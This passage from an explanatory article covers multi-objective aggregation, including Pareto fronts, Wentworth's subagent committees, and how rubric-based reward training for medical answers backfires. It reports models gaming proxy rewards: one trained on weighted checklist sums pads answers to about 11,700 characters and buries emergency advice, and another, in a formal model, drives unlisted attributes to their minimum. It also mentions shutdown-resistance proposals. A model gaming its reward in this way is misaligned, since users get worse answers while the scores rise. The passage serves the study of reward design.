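This argument holds only if the choice of science plan affects nothing else. Suppose the better science plan uses seven hours of battery power and the worse one uses four. If the robot has ten hours and needs five to return, it can get home only after the worse plan. To discard sub-plans safely, the agent has to count battery use as an extra objective and keep the four-hour plan as well. The same applies to any other side effect, such as where the robot ends up. When outcomes are uncertain, the better sub-plan must also be at least as good in every possible outcome.

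How much this saves depends on how many sub-plans are undominated. Suppose there are *n* options with independent, random scores on two objectives. Sort them from best to worst on the first objective. The *i*th option is undominated only if it has the best second score among the first *i*, which has probability 1/*i*. The expected size of the front is therefore

1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + … + 1/*n*,

which is about 7 for 1,000 options.

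With more objectives, the same sorting argument applies to the objectives that remain. If *E*(*k*, *n*) is the expected number of undominated options with *k* objectives, then

*E*(*k*, *n*) = *E*(*k* − 1, 1)/1 + *E*(*k* − 1, 2)/2 + … + *E*(*k* − 1, *n*)/*n*.

For 1,000 options this gives:

| Objectives | Expected number of undominated options |
|---|---|
| 2 | 7 |
| 3 | 29 |
| 4 | 76 |
| 5 | 157 |

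A common approximation keeps only the leading term, (ln *n*)^(*k*−1)/(*k* − 1)!, which gives 95 for 1,000 options and five objectives. This shows how the Pareto front grows, but the estimate is too low at that number of options. Conflict between the objectives makes the front larger, and agreement makes it smaller.

Suppose the robot has 100 science plans and 100 return plans with random scores, which makes 10,000 possible missions. If the two choices don't affect each other, about five science plans and one return plan remain, so the agent has to compare only about five missions. If battery use also counts as an objective for each choice, about 14 science plans and five return plans remain, leaving about 74 missions.

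Training a separate policy for every trade-off also takes more compute as fronts grow. A full grid of weights with steps of 0.1 has 11 points for two objectives, 66 for three and 1,001 for five. Ambadkar and colleagues instead train one policy that takes the weights as an input, so users can change the weights whenever they use the agent.

Jiang and colleagues point out that such a policy may reach a high hypervolume through a few excellent solutions while producing dominated solutions for many other weights. They therefore also measure the proportion of its solutions that are undominated.

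### Agents that act only when no sub-agent objects

An agent could also act without combining its objectives. In the post *Why Subagents?*, the AI researcher John Wentworth described an agent as a committee of sub-agents, each with its own utility function and a veto. The agent moves from its current option to another only if no sub-agent would be worse off. With one sub-agent per leaf, the survey robot would exchange plan C for plan B, but would keep plan A, B or D if it started with any of them.

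This agent's preferences are incomplete because it neither ranks A and B nor treats them as equally good. Wentworth argued that others still can't exploit it, because each exchange it makes leaves some sub-agent better off and none worse off, so it never pays for a series of exchanges that returns it to where it started. He also argued that a market behaves this way, because traders accept only exchanges that suit them, so a market can be efficient without maximising any utility function.

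Four years later, *Why Not Subagents?*, by Wentworth and a co-author, retracted the argument. An agent that can't be exploited can still miss opportunities. *A stylized dialogue on John Wentworth's claims about markets* gives the example of a trader who refuses to trade one mushroom for one pepper and also refuses to trade one pepper for two mushrooms. Accepting both trades would leave the trader with an extra mushroom.

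*Why Not Subagents?* shows how a committee can avoid such losses. Two people, John and David, share a pizza and have these utilities:

| Topping | John | David |
|---|---|---|
| Mushroom | 2 | 1 |
| Anchovy | 1 | 3 |
| Pepperoni | 3 | 2 |

John and David both prefer pepperoni to mushroom. But John vetoes any change from mushroom to anchovy, and David vetoes any change from anchovy to pepperoni, so they cannot get from mushroom to pepperoni by way of anchovy. The post proposes that, with some probability, each gives up a veto in exchange for the other doing the same.

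To see why probability matters, suppose that on a third of days they have mushroom and someone offers them anchovy, and on the other days they have anchovy and someone offers them pepperoni:

| Agreement | John's average | David's average |
|---|---|---|
| Both keep their vetoes | 1.33 | 2.33 |
| Both give up their vetoes | 2.33 | 2.33 |
| John gives up his veto, and David gives up his half the time | 1.67 | 2.67 |

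If both give up their vetoes completely, only John gains. Under the last agreement they eat anchovy as often as before, but pepperoni replaces mushroom, so both gain. The post concludes that a committee has an incentive to keep making such agreements until it has complete preferences and acts like a single utility maximiser.

The post lists several weaknesses in this argument. The sub-agents look ahead when they make an agreement but ignore the future when they trade. They might also disagree about which offers are likely, in which case there may be no probabilities that suit them both. In a reply to *Why Not Subagents?*, a commenter objects more fundamentally that the argument considers only one way of acting on incomplete preferences. The commenter agrees that a short-sighted veto leads to dominated strategies but denies that other rules must. For example, an agent could look at all its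 possible strategies in advance and follow any undominated one, without ranking the others.

Mixed strategies narrow this disagreement. If the agent can randomise between strategies, the achievable expected utilities form a convex set, so any undominated strategy maximises some weighted sum of the sub-agents' utilities. An observer could therefore describe the agent's behaviour in that situation as maximising a utility function. But the weights may differ in the next situation, and the objection doesn't require the agent to keep them fixed. This matters in practice because one proposal for building AI systems that don't resist being shut down relies on incomplete preferences. If such systems tend to complete their preferences, the proposal might fail.

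### What each approach asks of the designer

These approaches differ most in what someone has to decide, and when:

| Approach | Decisions before training | Decisions afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| Linear scalarisation | One weight per leaf | None |
| Chebyshev scalarisation | Weights and an ideal point | None |
| Hierarchy of aggregators | A rule for every composite goal | None |
| One policy for all weights | The type of rule, such as a weighted sum | The weights, at each use |
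| Pareto methods | Which objectives to include | Which solution to use |
| Committee with vetoes | The sub-agents and the starting option | None, unless the sub-agents bargain |

A weighted sum is the simplest choice when the designer knows the exchange rates between objectives and those rates stay the same at every level of performance. If balance within each run matters, a nonlinear aggregator is worth the extra work of tracking past rewards. Pareto methods suit a designer who can't state the trade-off in advance but could recognise a good compromise, as long as there are few enough solutions to look through.

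A designer can also combine the approaches by aggregating only where the trade-offs are clear. Suppose 1,000 random plans are scored on five leaves, and the designer is confident about how to combine three of the leaves into a science score and the other two into a return score. With strictly monotone aggregators, about 7 plans are undominated on the two composite goals, compared with 157 on the five leaves. The designer can then compare those 7 directly.

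## What happens when a model is trained to maximise the combined score?

An aggregator used on a fixed list of options only has to rank those options correctly. Training a model to maximise the combined score demands more of the aggregator, because the model can produce options that nobody thought to list.

Suppose a rubric for medical answers has ten equally weighted pass-or-fail criteria, and one of them, telling the user to go to hospital, matters more than the other nine together. One answer passes that criterion and six others, and a second passes it and four others. The weighted sum ranks them correctly, 0.7 to 0.5. But a third answer that passes the other nine and never mentions the hospital scores 0.9, because the sum lets nine minor successes compensate for one serious failure. This doesn't violate dominance, since neither the first answer nor the third does at least as well as the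 other on every criterion. The flaw is harmless as long as nobody writes an answer like the third, but training makes high-scoring answers more likely, so it will favour such an answer once the model happens to produce one.

The difficulty of each sub-goal also matters. A reminder to drink water takes one sentence, while a correct decision about urgency requires medical reasoning. If both earn the same number of points, the model will probably learn the reminder first.

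### Sub-goals left out of the score

Compensation affects sub-goals that the score includes, but a sub-goal can also be missing from the score and so have no weight. *Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) models what happens to such a sub-goal. In the model, the world has several attributes, each with a lowest possible value. A person's utility and a cost function *C* both rise with each attribute, and only states with *C* ≤ 0 are feasible. A robot maximises a proxy, which is a strictly increasing function of only some of the attributes.

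If the robot settles on a final state, every omitted attribute is at its minimum:

1. Suppose an omitted attribute is above its minimum in the final state.
2. Lowering it slightly reduces *C* and leaves the proxy unchanged.
3. The robot can spend the freed resources on an attribute in the proxy, which raises the proxy.
4. The state was therefore not the best one for the proxy, so the robot would not have settled there.

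Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell illustrate this with a system that recommends content. Utility is the sum of advertising revenue, engagement quality, content diversity and community well-being, and the squares of the four can add up to at most 100. The proxy includes only revenue and engagement. Suppose these two start at 3 and the other two at 6.4, for a total of 18.8. Shifting resources to revenue and engagement can at first raise the total, up to 20 when all four are at 5. If no attribute can fall below 0, continuing to maximise the proxy leaves revenue and engagement at about 7.1 each and the other two at 0, for a total of 14.1.

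An attribute at its minimum isn't always a disaster, so the paper also gives two conditions under which the loss can be arbitrarily large. The first is that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either infeasible or undesirable. This holds, for example, when utility and cost are both sums over the attributes, each unit of an attribute costs at least some fixed positive amount, and the utility gained per unit of cost shrinks towards 0 as an attribute grows. The second is that an omitted attribute can fall far enough. Leaf scores between 0 and 1 limit the loss, although a score of 0 may still represent a lost robot.

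The argument depends on shared resources. If the robot can hold the omitted attributes at their current levels, and the proxy values the others as the person does, any gain in the proxy is a real gain. The person can also keep updating the proxy, which works for small steps if the robot wastes nothing and the proxy always covers the attributes that currently give the most utility per unit of resource. Both remedies are demanding, because the first requires the robot to avoid side effects on things nobody listed and the second requires the person to notice those side effects in time.

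A reader's attention is one such shared resource. Each extra sentence in an answer may satisfy a listed criterion but make the important advice harder to find.

### Higher coverage, worse answers

*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) reports a large loss of this sort. The researchers trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, to answer medical questions. They used GRPO for 300 steps, with a weighted sum over checklists of typically 20 to 30 criteria as the reward. They then scored the model in two ways on HealthBench:

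- **Rubric coverage** uses criteria specific to each question, the kind of checklist the model trained on.
- **Appropriateness** uses criteria that physicians agreed on and that the researchers kept out of training. One asks whether the answer states an emergency referral clearly, without burying it in text.

Coverage rose from 26.6 to 32.1, while appropriateness fell from 54.1 to 26.0. The trained results are averages over three runs. With the 8-billion-parameter model, appropriateness fell from 62.5 to 29.5.

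Answers also grew from about 3,000 to 11,700 characters. The trained model's reply to the message "My baby has a fever" was 10,890 characters long and failed both physician criteria for the case.

A language model, DeepSeek-V4-Pro, assigned both scores. Its agreement with physicians' verdicts was 0.62, compared with 0.65 for the average physician, so it is a reasonable but imperfect substitute. The size of the drop depends on the judge. It was only 8.2 points with Doubao-lite, which is from the same family as the judge used in training. When two judges compared answers without a rubric, both preferred the untrained model, in 66% and 94% of the pairs they decided.

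### Changing one thing at a time

The researchers retrained the 4B model with different rewards to find the cause:

| Reward | Appropriateness | Coverage | Characters |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (untrained model) | 54.1 | 26.6 | 3,000 |
| Weighted sum | 26.0 | 32.1 | 11,700 |
| Weighted sum, half the length limit | 27.1 | 30.4 | 6,800 |
| Weighted sum, critical criteria count triple | 25.3 | 32.0 | 12,400 |
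| Weighted sum, strong KL penalty | 49.3 | 28.4 | 4,100 |
| Same criteria in all-or-nothing groups | 34.9 | 33.8 | 10,400 |
| Same criteria, one overall score | 36.7 | 34.9 | 10,700 |
| ProRubric | 36.8 | 35.0 | 9,800 |

Shortening the answers by 42% barely helped, so length alone doesn't explain the drop. Tripling the weight of critical criteria didn't help either.

A KL penalty discourages the model from moving away from its original behaviour, so it is a rough way of limiting side effects. The strong penalty restored most of the lost appropriateness but kept only 1.8 points of the coverage gain. The paper describes this as recovering appropriateness by stopping learning.

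To test the data, the researchers trained the model to imitate answers released with the same dataset, each of which had the highest rubric score out of six. Appropriateness rose to 66.3. Choosing the best of six only ranks a fixed list, so this result fits the idea that rubrics are safer for selection than for training. The comparison isn't exact, because the result also depends on how good the six answers were.

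A third evaluation judge, GPT-5.6-luna, ranked the models in nearly the same order as DeepSeek-V4-Pro. But all the rubric-trained models had the same training judge, so these checks test the measurement of the loss but not how much the training judge contributed to it.

Changing the aggregation recovered some of the 28.1 points lost. Putting the original criteria, with their wording unchanged, into groups in which every criterion had to be met recovered 8.9 points, about a third of the loss. Asking the judge for one overall score on the whole checklist recovered 10.7.

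ProRubric, the paper's own method, also rewrites each group. Before training, a language model sorts a checklist into two to five groups that follow the phases of a consultation, and writes one description for each. It also gives each group a failure clause, which names something, such as delaying urgent care, that makes the group fail whatever else the answer contains. A group's weight is the sum of its criteria's weights. Because verdicts are pass or fail, the design amounts to taking the minimum within each group and a weighted mean across groups.

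ProRubric raised appropriateness to 36.8 without losing coverage, but that score was still 17.3 points below the untrained model's. Removing the failure clauses lowered appropriateness to 34.5. Giving partial credit for each group left it at 36.3, so the experiment doesn't show that all-or-nothing scoring is necessary.

### What each criterion pays

Grouping changes how much the model gains by improving on one criterion. Let *pᵢ* be the probability that an answer satisfies criterion *i*, *wᵢ* its weight and *W* the total weight. Under a weighted sum, the expected reward is

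(*w*₁*p*₁ + … + *wₘpₘ*)/*W*,

so raising *pᵢ* always pays at the rate *wᵢ*/*W*, whatever else the answer contains. With groups, the rate follows in three steps:

1. A group with weight *Wₖ* contributes *Wₖ*/*W* if all its criteria hold and nothing otherwise.
2. If the criteria hold independently, the group passes with a probability equal to the product of its *p*s. Its expected contribution is *Wₖ*/*W* times that product.
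3. Criterion *i* appears in only one group, and only once in that group's product. Raising *pᵢ* therefore pays at the rate

(*Wₖ*/*W*) × the product of *pⱼ* over the other criteria *j* in the group.

Suppose ten criteria have equal weights, and three of them form a group. One is the decision about urgency, which the model gets right 20% of the time, and the other two are easy criteria that it meets 50% of the time. Under the sum, the expected score rises by 0.1 times any increase in the probability of meeting a criterion. With grouping, that multiplier is 0.3 times the probabilities of meeting the other two criteria in the group, so it is 0.3 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.075 for the decision and 0.3 × 0.2 × 0.5 = 0.03 for each easy criterion. When the model meets each easy criterion 90% of the time, the multiplier for the decision rises to 0.243, more than twice its value under the sum.

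A weakness of the same formula is that improving on one criterion barely raises the reward if the model rarely meets any criterion in that group. When the researchers merged all the criteria into a single group, every answer received the same reward in about two-thirds of the sets of answers to one prompt. The model learns nothing from such a set under GRPO because every advantage is 0. Coverage was 33.5 with a single group and 35.0 with several.

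Incentives can also be measured before any training. The researchers edited the untrained model's answers to 300 clinical cases and recorded how each reward changed, in points out of 100:

| Edit | Weighted sum | Same criteria, grouped | ProRubric |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name a relevant item without discussing it | +7.3 | −0.3 | +2.2 |
| Name only the topic | −0.4 | +0.6 | −3.8 |
| Recommend a needless high-risk test | +0.3 | −1.4 | −5.8 |
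| Delete the key advice | −0.9 | −0.8 | −2.2 |
| Paraphrase | +1.1 | +1.1 | +1.0 |

Under the weighted sum, an answer could omit its key advice, name one extra item and score higher. Grouping removed the reward for naming items, and ProRubric penalised the needless test.

But none of the three rewards fell much more when the key advice was lost than it did after a paraphrase. The formula suggests this is because a group that already fails scores no lower when another of its criteria fails. The test therefore gives stronger support to the claim that grouping discourages empty mentions than to the claim that it encourages the right decision.

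### Where regrouping stops working

ProRubric still adds up its groups' scores, so a high score in one can make up for a low score in another. In one of the paper's examples, a user has neck and abdominal pain after a car accident. The original 32 criteria become four groups, with weights of 59 for recognising the emergency, 118 for possible causes, 36 for the expected tests and 20 for clear communication. An answer that fails to recognise the emergency can earn 174 of 233 points, or 75%.

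Extra material also still raises the reward. On 35 medical answers, appending relevant content that no criterion required raised the weighted sum by 41.4 points and ProRubric's reward by 48.8. Appropriateness kept falling during training under both rewards. In a repeat of the experiment, it fell from 55.8 to 35.9 within 50 steps under the weighted sum and to 50.3 under ProRubric. By step 300, it had fallen to 23.8 and 35.3, respectively.

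Part of the loss may come from a missing sub-goal rather than from the aggregation. The researchers added one criterion to every checklist, requiring the answer to address the question, stay in scope and suit the user. Under the weighted sum, appropriateness rose from 26.0 to 34.2, almost as much as it rose from grouping the original criteria. With ProRubric, it rose from 36.8 to 43.1. The researchers don't count the criterion as part of their method because it nearly duplicates the physician criteria. Even so, the result supports an explanation that *Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* attributes to Mahmoud and colleagues, who saw the same reversal earlier in 2026 and blamed rubrics that leave out important failures.

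The effect also varies by subject. Training on a weighted sum lowered scores on a separate measure of appropriateness by 28.9 points in medicine, 11.2 in science and 7.1 in dialogue, but raised them by 16.0 in creative and other writing. In science, grouping the criteria without rewording them recovered at most 3.2 points, while ProRubric's rewritten groups recovered 7.5, so the wording mattered there as well as the aggregation.

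### Logarithms as a softer "all must hold"

A smoother way to limit compensation is older. *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models* (2024) deals with reward models that learn from people's choices between pairs of answers. Only differences between such rewards have a meaning, so the method subtracts the reward *r*₀ of a reference answer to the same prompt and then transforms the result:

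*u* = log σ(*r* − *r*₀), where σ(*z*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*z*)).

The function σ turns the difference into a probability that the answer is good, so *u* is the logarithm of that probability. Adding the utilities of several sub-goals therefore ranks answers by the product of these probabilities. If the sub-goals are independent, that product is the probability that the answer meets all of them.

For example, one answer might have centred rewards of 4 and −2 on two sub-goals, and another might have 0.5 on both. The first answer has the higher plain sum, 2 to 1. After the transform, the first has a 12% chance of satisfying both sub-goals and the second a 39% chance, so the second ranks higher. Raising the first answer's 4 to 8 would add 4 to its plain sum but only 0.02 to its transformed sum.

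This rule is strictly monotone. Unlike an all-or-nothing group, it rewards progress on one sub-goal even when another is failing, because each term in the sum has its own slope. But bad results can still compensate for each other. When *z* is far below 0, log σ(*z*) is almost equal to *z*, so two very poor scores trade off nearly one for one, as in the plain sum.

### A gate on essential criteria

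In *Reinforcement Learning with Robust Rubric Rewards*, Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) use a much harsher rule to train a model that answers questions about images. Their rubrics label each criterion as essential or additional. The reward is a weighted sum of all the criterion scores, but it becomes 0 if any essential criterion scores below 0.5, or if two or more essential criteria score at least 0.5 but less than 1. Additional criteria can therefore raise the reward only when the answer does well enough on the essential ones. Repetition loops and mixed languages also reduce the reward to 0.

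Before applying the gate, the method stretches each criterion's scores within a group of answers to the same question. If all the scores are above a threshold, the lowest becomes 0.5 and the highest becomes 1. This separates answers that would otherwise score almost the same, but whether an answer passes the gate then depends on the other answers. Suppose an answer scores 0.96 on both of two essential criteria. If every other answer does the same, all the scores become 1 and the answer passes. If the only other answer scores 0.99 on both, the first answer's scores become 0.5 and its reward is 0. The rule is still monotone within a single group.

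Yu and colleagues compared their method with training that rewards only a checkable final answer. They used three sets of training data and averaged the results over 15 benchmarks. The untrained model scored 73.5:

| Training data | Final answer only | Rubric with gate |
|---|---|---|
| ViRL | 76.4 | 77.7 |
| OpenMMR | 76.4 | 78.1 |
| DeepVision | 77.4 | 78.2 |

The figures for both methods come from the saved version of each model that did best on these same benchmarks, so they are probably somewhat optimistic. The methods also differ in several ways, including the criteria, the stretching and the gate, so the comparison shows that a gated rubric can work but not how much the gate contributes.

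The gate had unusually reliable inputs. The rubrics had about three criteria per question, and for 61% of the criteria, a language model extracted the relevant value from the answer and a program checked it. The system scored 95.0% of criteria correctly on ordinary answers, but it gave undeserved credit 18.0% of the time on answers designed to fool it. Without the checking programs, that rate was 21.2%.

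### Why did one kind of gate help and another hurt?

Grouping criteria improved the medical model, yet the hard gates that Lv and colleagues tested against GEAR did worse than a flat sum. On HealthBench, the flat sum scored 56.7 and hard gates 54.6 with Qwen2.5-7B. The three experiments used the word "gate", or something close to it, for different rules:

| | Hard gates tested against GEAR | Same criteria, grouped | Essential-criteria gate |
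|---|---|---|---|
| Trigger | An unmet prerequisite or activating condition | Any unmet criterion in the group | One failed or two partly met essential criteria |
| What it cancels | The dependent criterion's credit or penalty | The group's credit | The whole reward |
| Who applies it | A formula, after separate verdicts | The judge, in one verdict per group | A formula, after separate scores |
| Training judge | Qwen3-8B | Doubao-mini | A specially trained judge and programs |
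| Compared with | Flat sum | Flat sum | Final answer only |

Strictness alone can't explain the difference, because grouping had the better result even though it can be stricter than hard gates. In a group of three equal criteria where one is a prerequisite for the other two, an answer that meets the prerequisite and only one of the others earns two-thirds of the credit with hard gates and none with grouping.

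Hard gates may have addressed less of the problem than grouping did. They cancel a criterion only when one of its listed conditions fails, so an easy criterion with no listed conditions still earns full credit. They can also cancel penalties. Grouping makes the credit for every criterion depend on the rest of its group.

Noise is another possible cause, because a gate applied by formula passes on every mistake in the verdicts it uses. If a judge is right about each criterion 95% of the time and its errors are independent, it gets all of eight criteria right only 66% of the time. A judge who reads the whole group and gives one verdict can also be wrong, but no formula compounds separate mistakes. Lv and colleagues suggest that hard gates discarded valid credit because of noisy verdicts, which is consistent with the small share of supported credit that survived. No experiment compared the two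 training judges on the same criteria, so it isn't known which was noisier.

Two other results suggest that it matters where the condition enters. Lv and colleagues did better than the flat sum when they wrote each condition into the criterion the judge reads. In the medical study, one overall score did about as well as ProRubric, while a hard rule applied to separate verdicts failed. The essential-criteria gate is also such a rule, but it had few criteria and more reliable checks. Shan and Shao likewise note that brittle gates tend to become simpler in methods that update their own rubrics during training.

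The studies also measured different things. Lv and colleagues used benchmark scores, which are closer to coverage than to appropriateness, so they might have missed an improvement in appropriateness from hard gates. Even the effect on coverage depends on the evaluator. In the medical study, grouping the original criteria raised coverage from 32.1 to 33.8 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro as the evaluator, but lowered it from 55.8 to 53.7 with Doubao-lite. That 2.1-point fall is the same size as the loss from hard gates on HealthBench. Differences between evaluators don't fully explain the conflict, though, because hard gates also scored lower than the flat sum when GPT-4.1 graded the HealthBench answers, averaging 53.6 compared with 55.2 across two models.

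The existing results can't separate these explanations, because the studies differ in models, rubrics, judges and measures. A direct test would train the same model twice, with the same judge and set of groups. It would apply the "all must hold" condition in the judge's instructions in one run and by formula in the other, then score both trained models on coverage and on the physician criteria.
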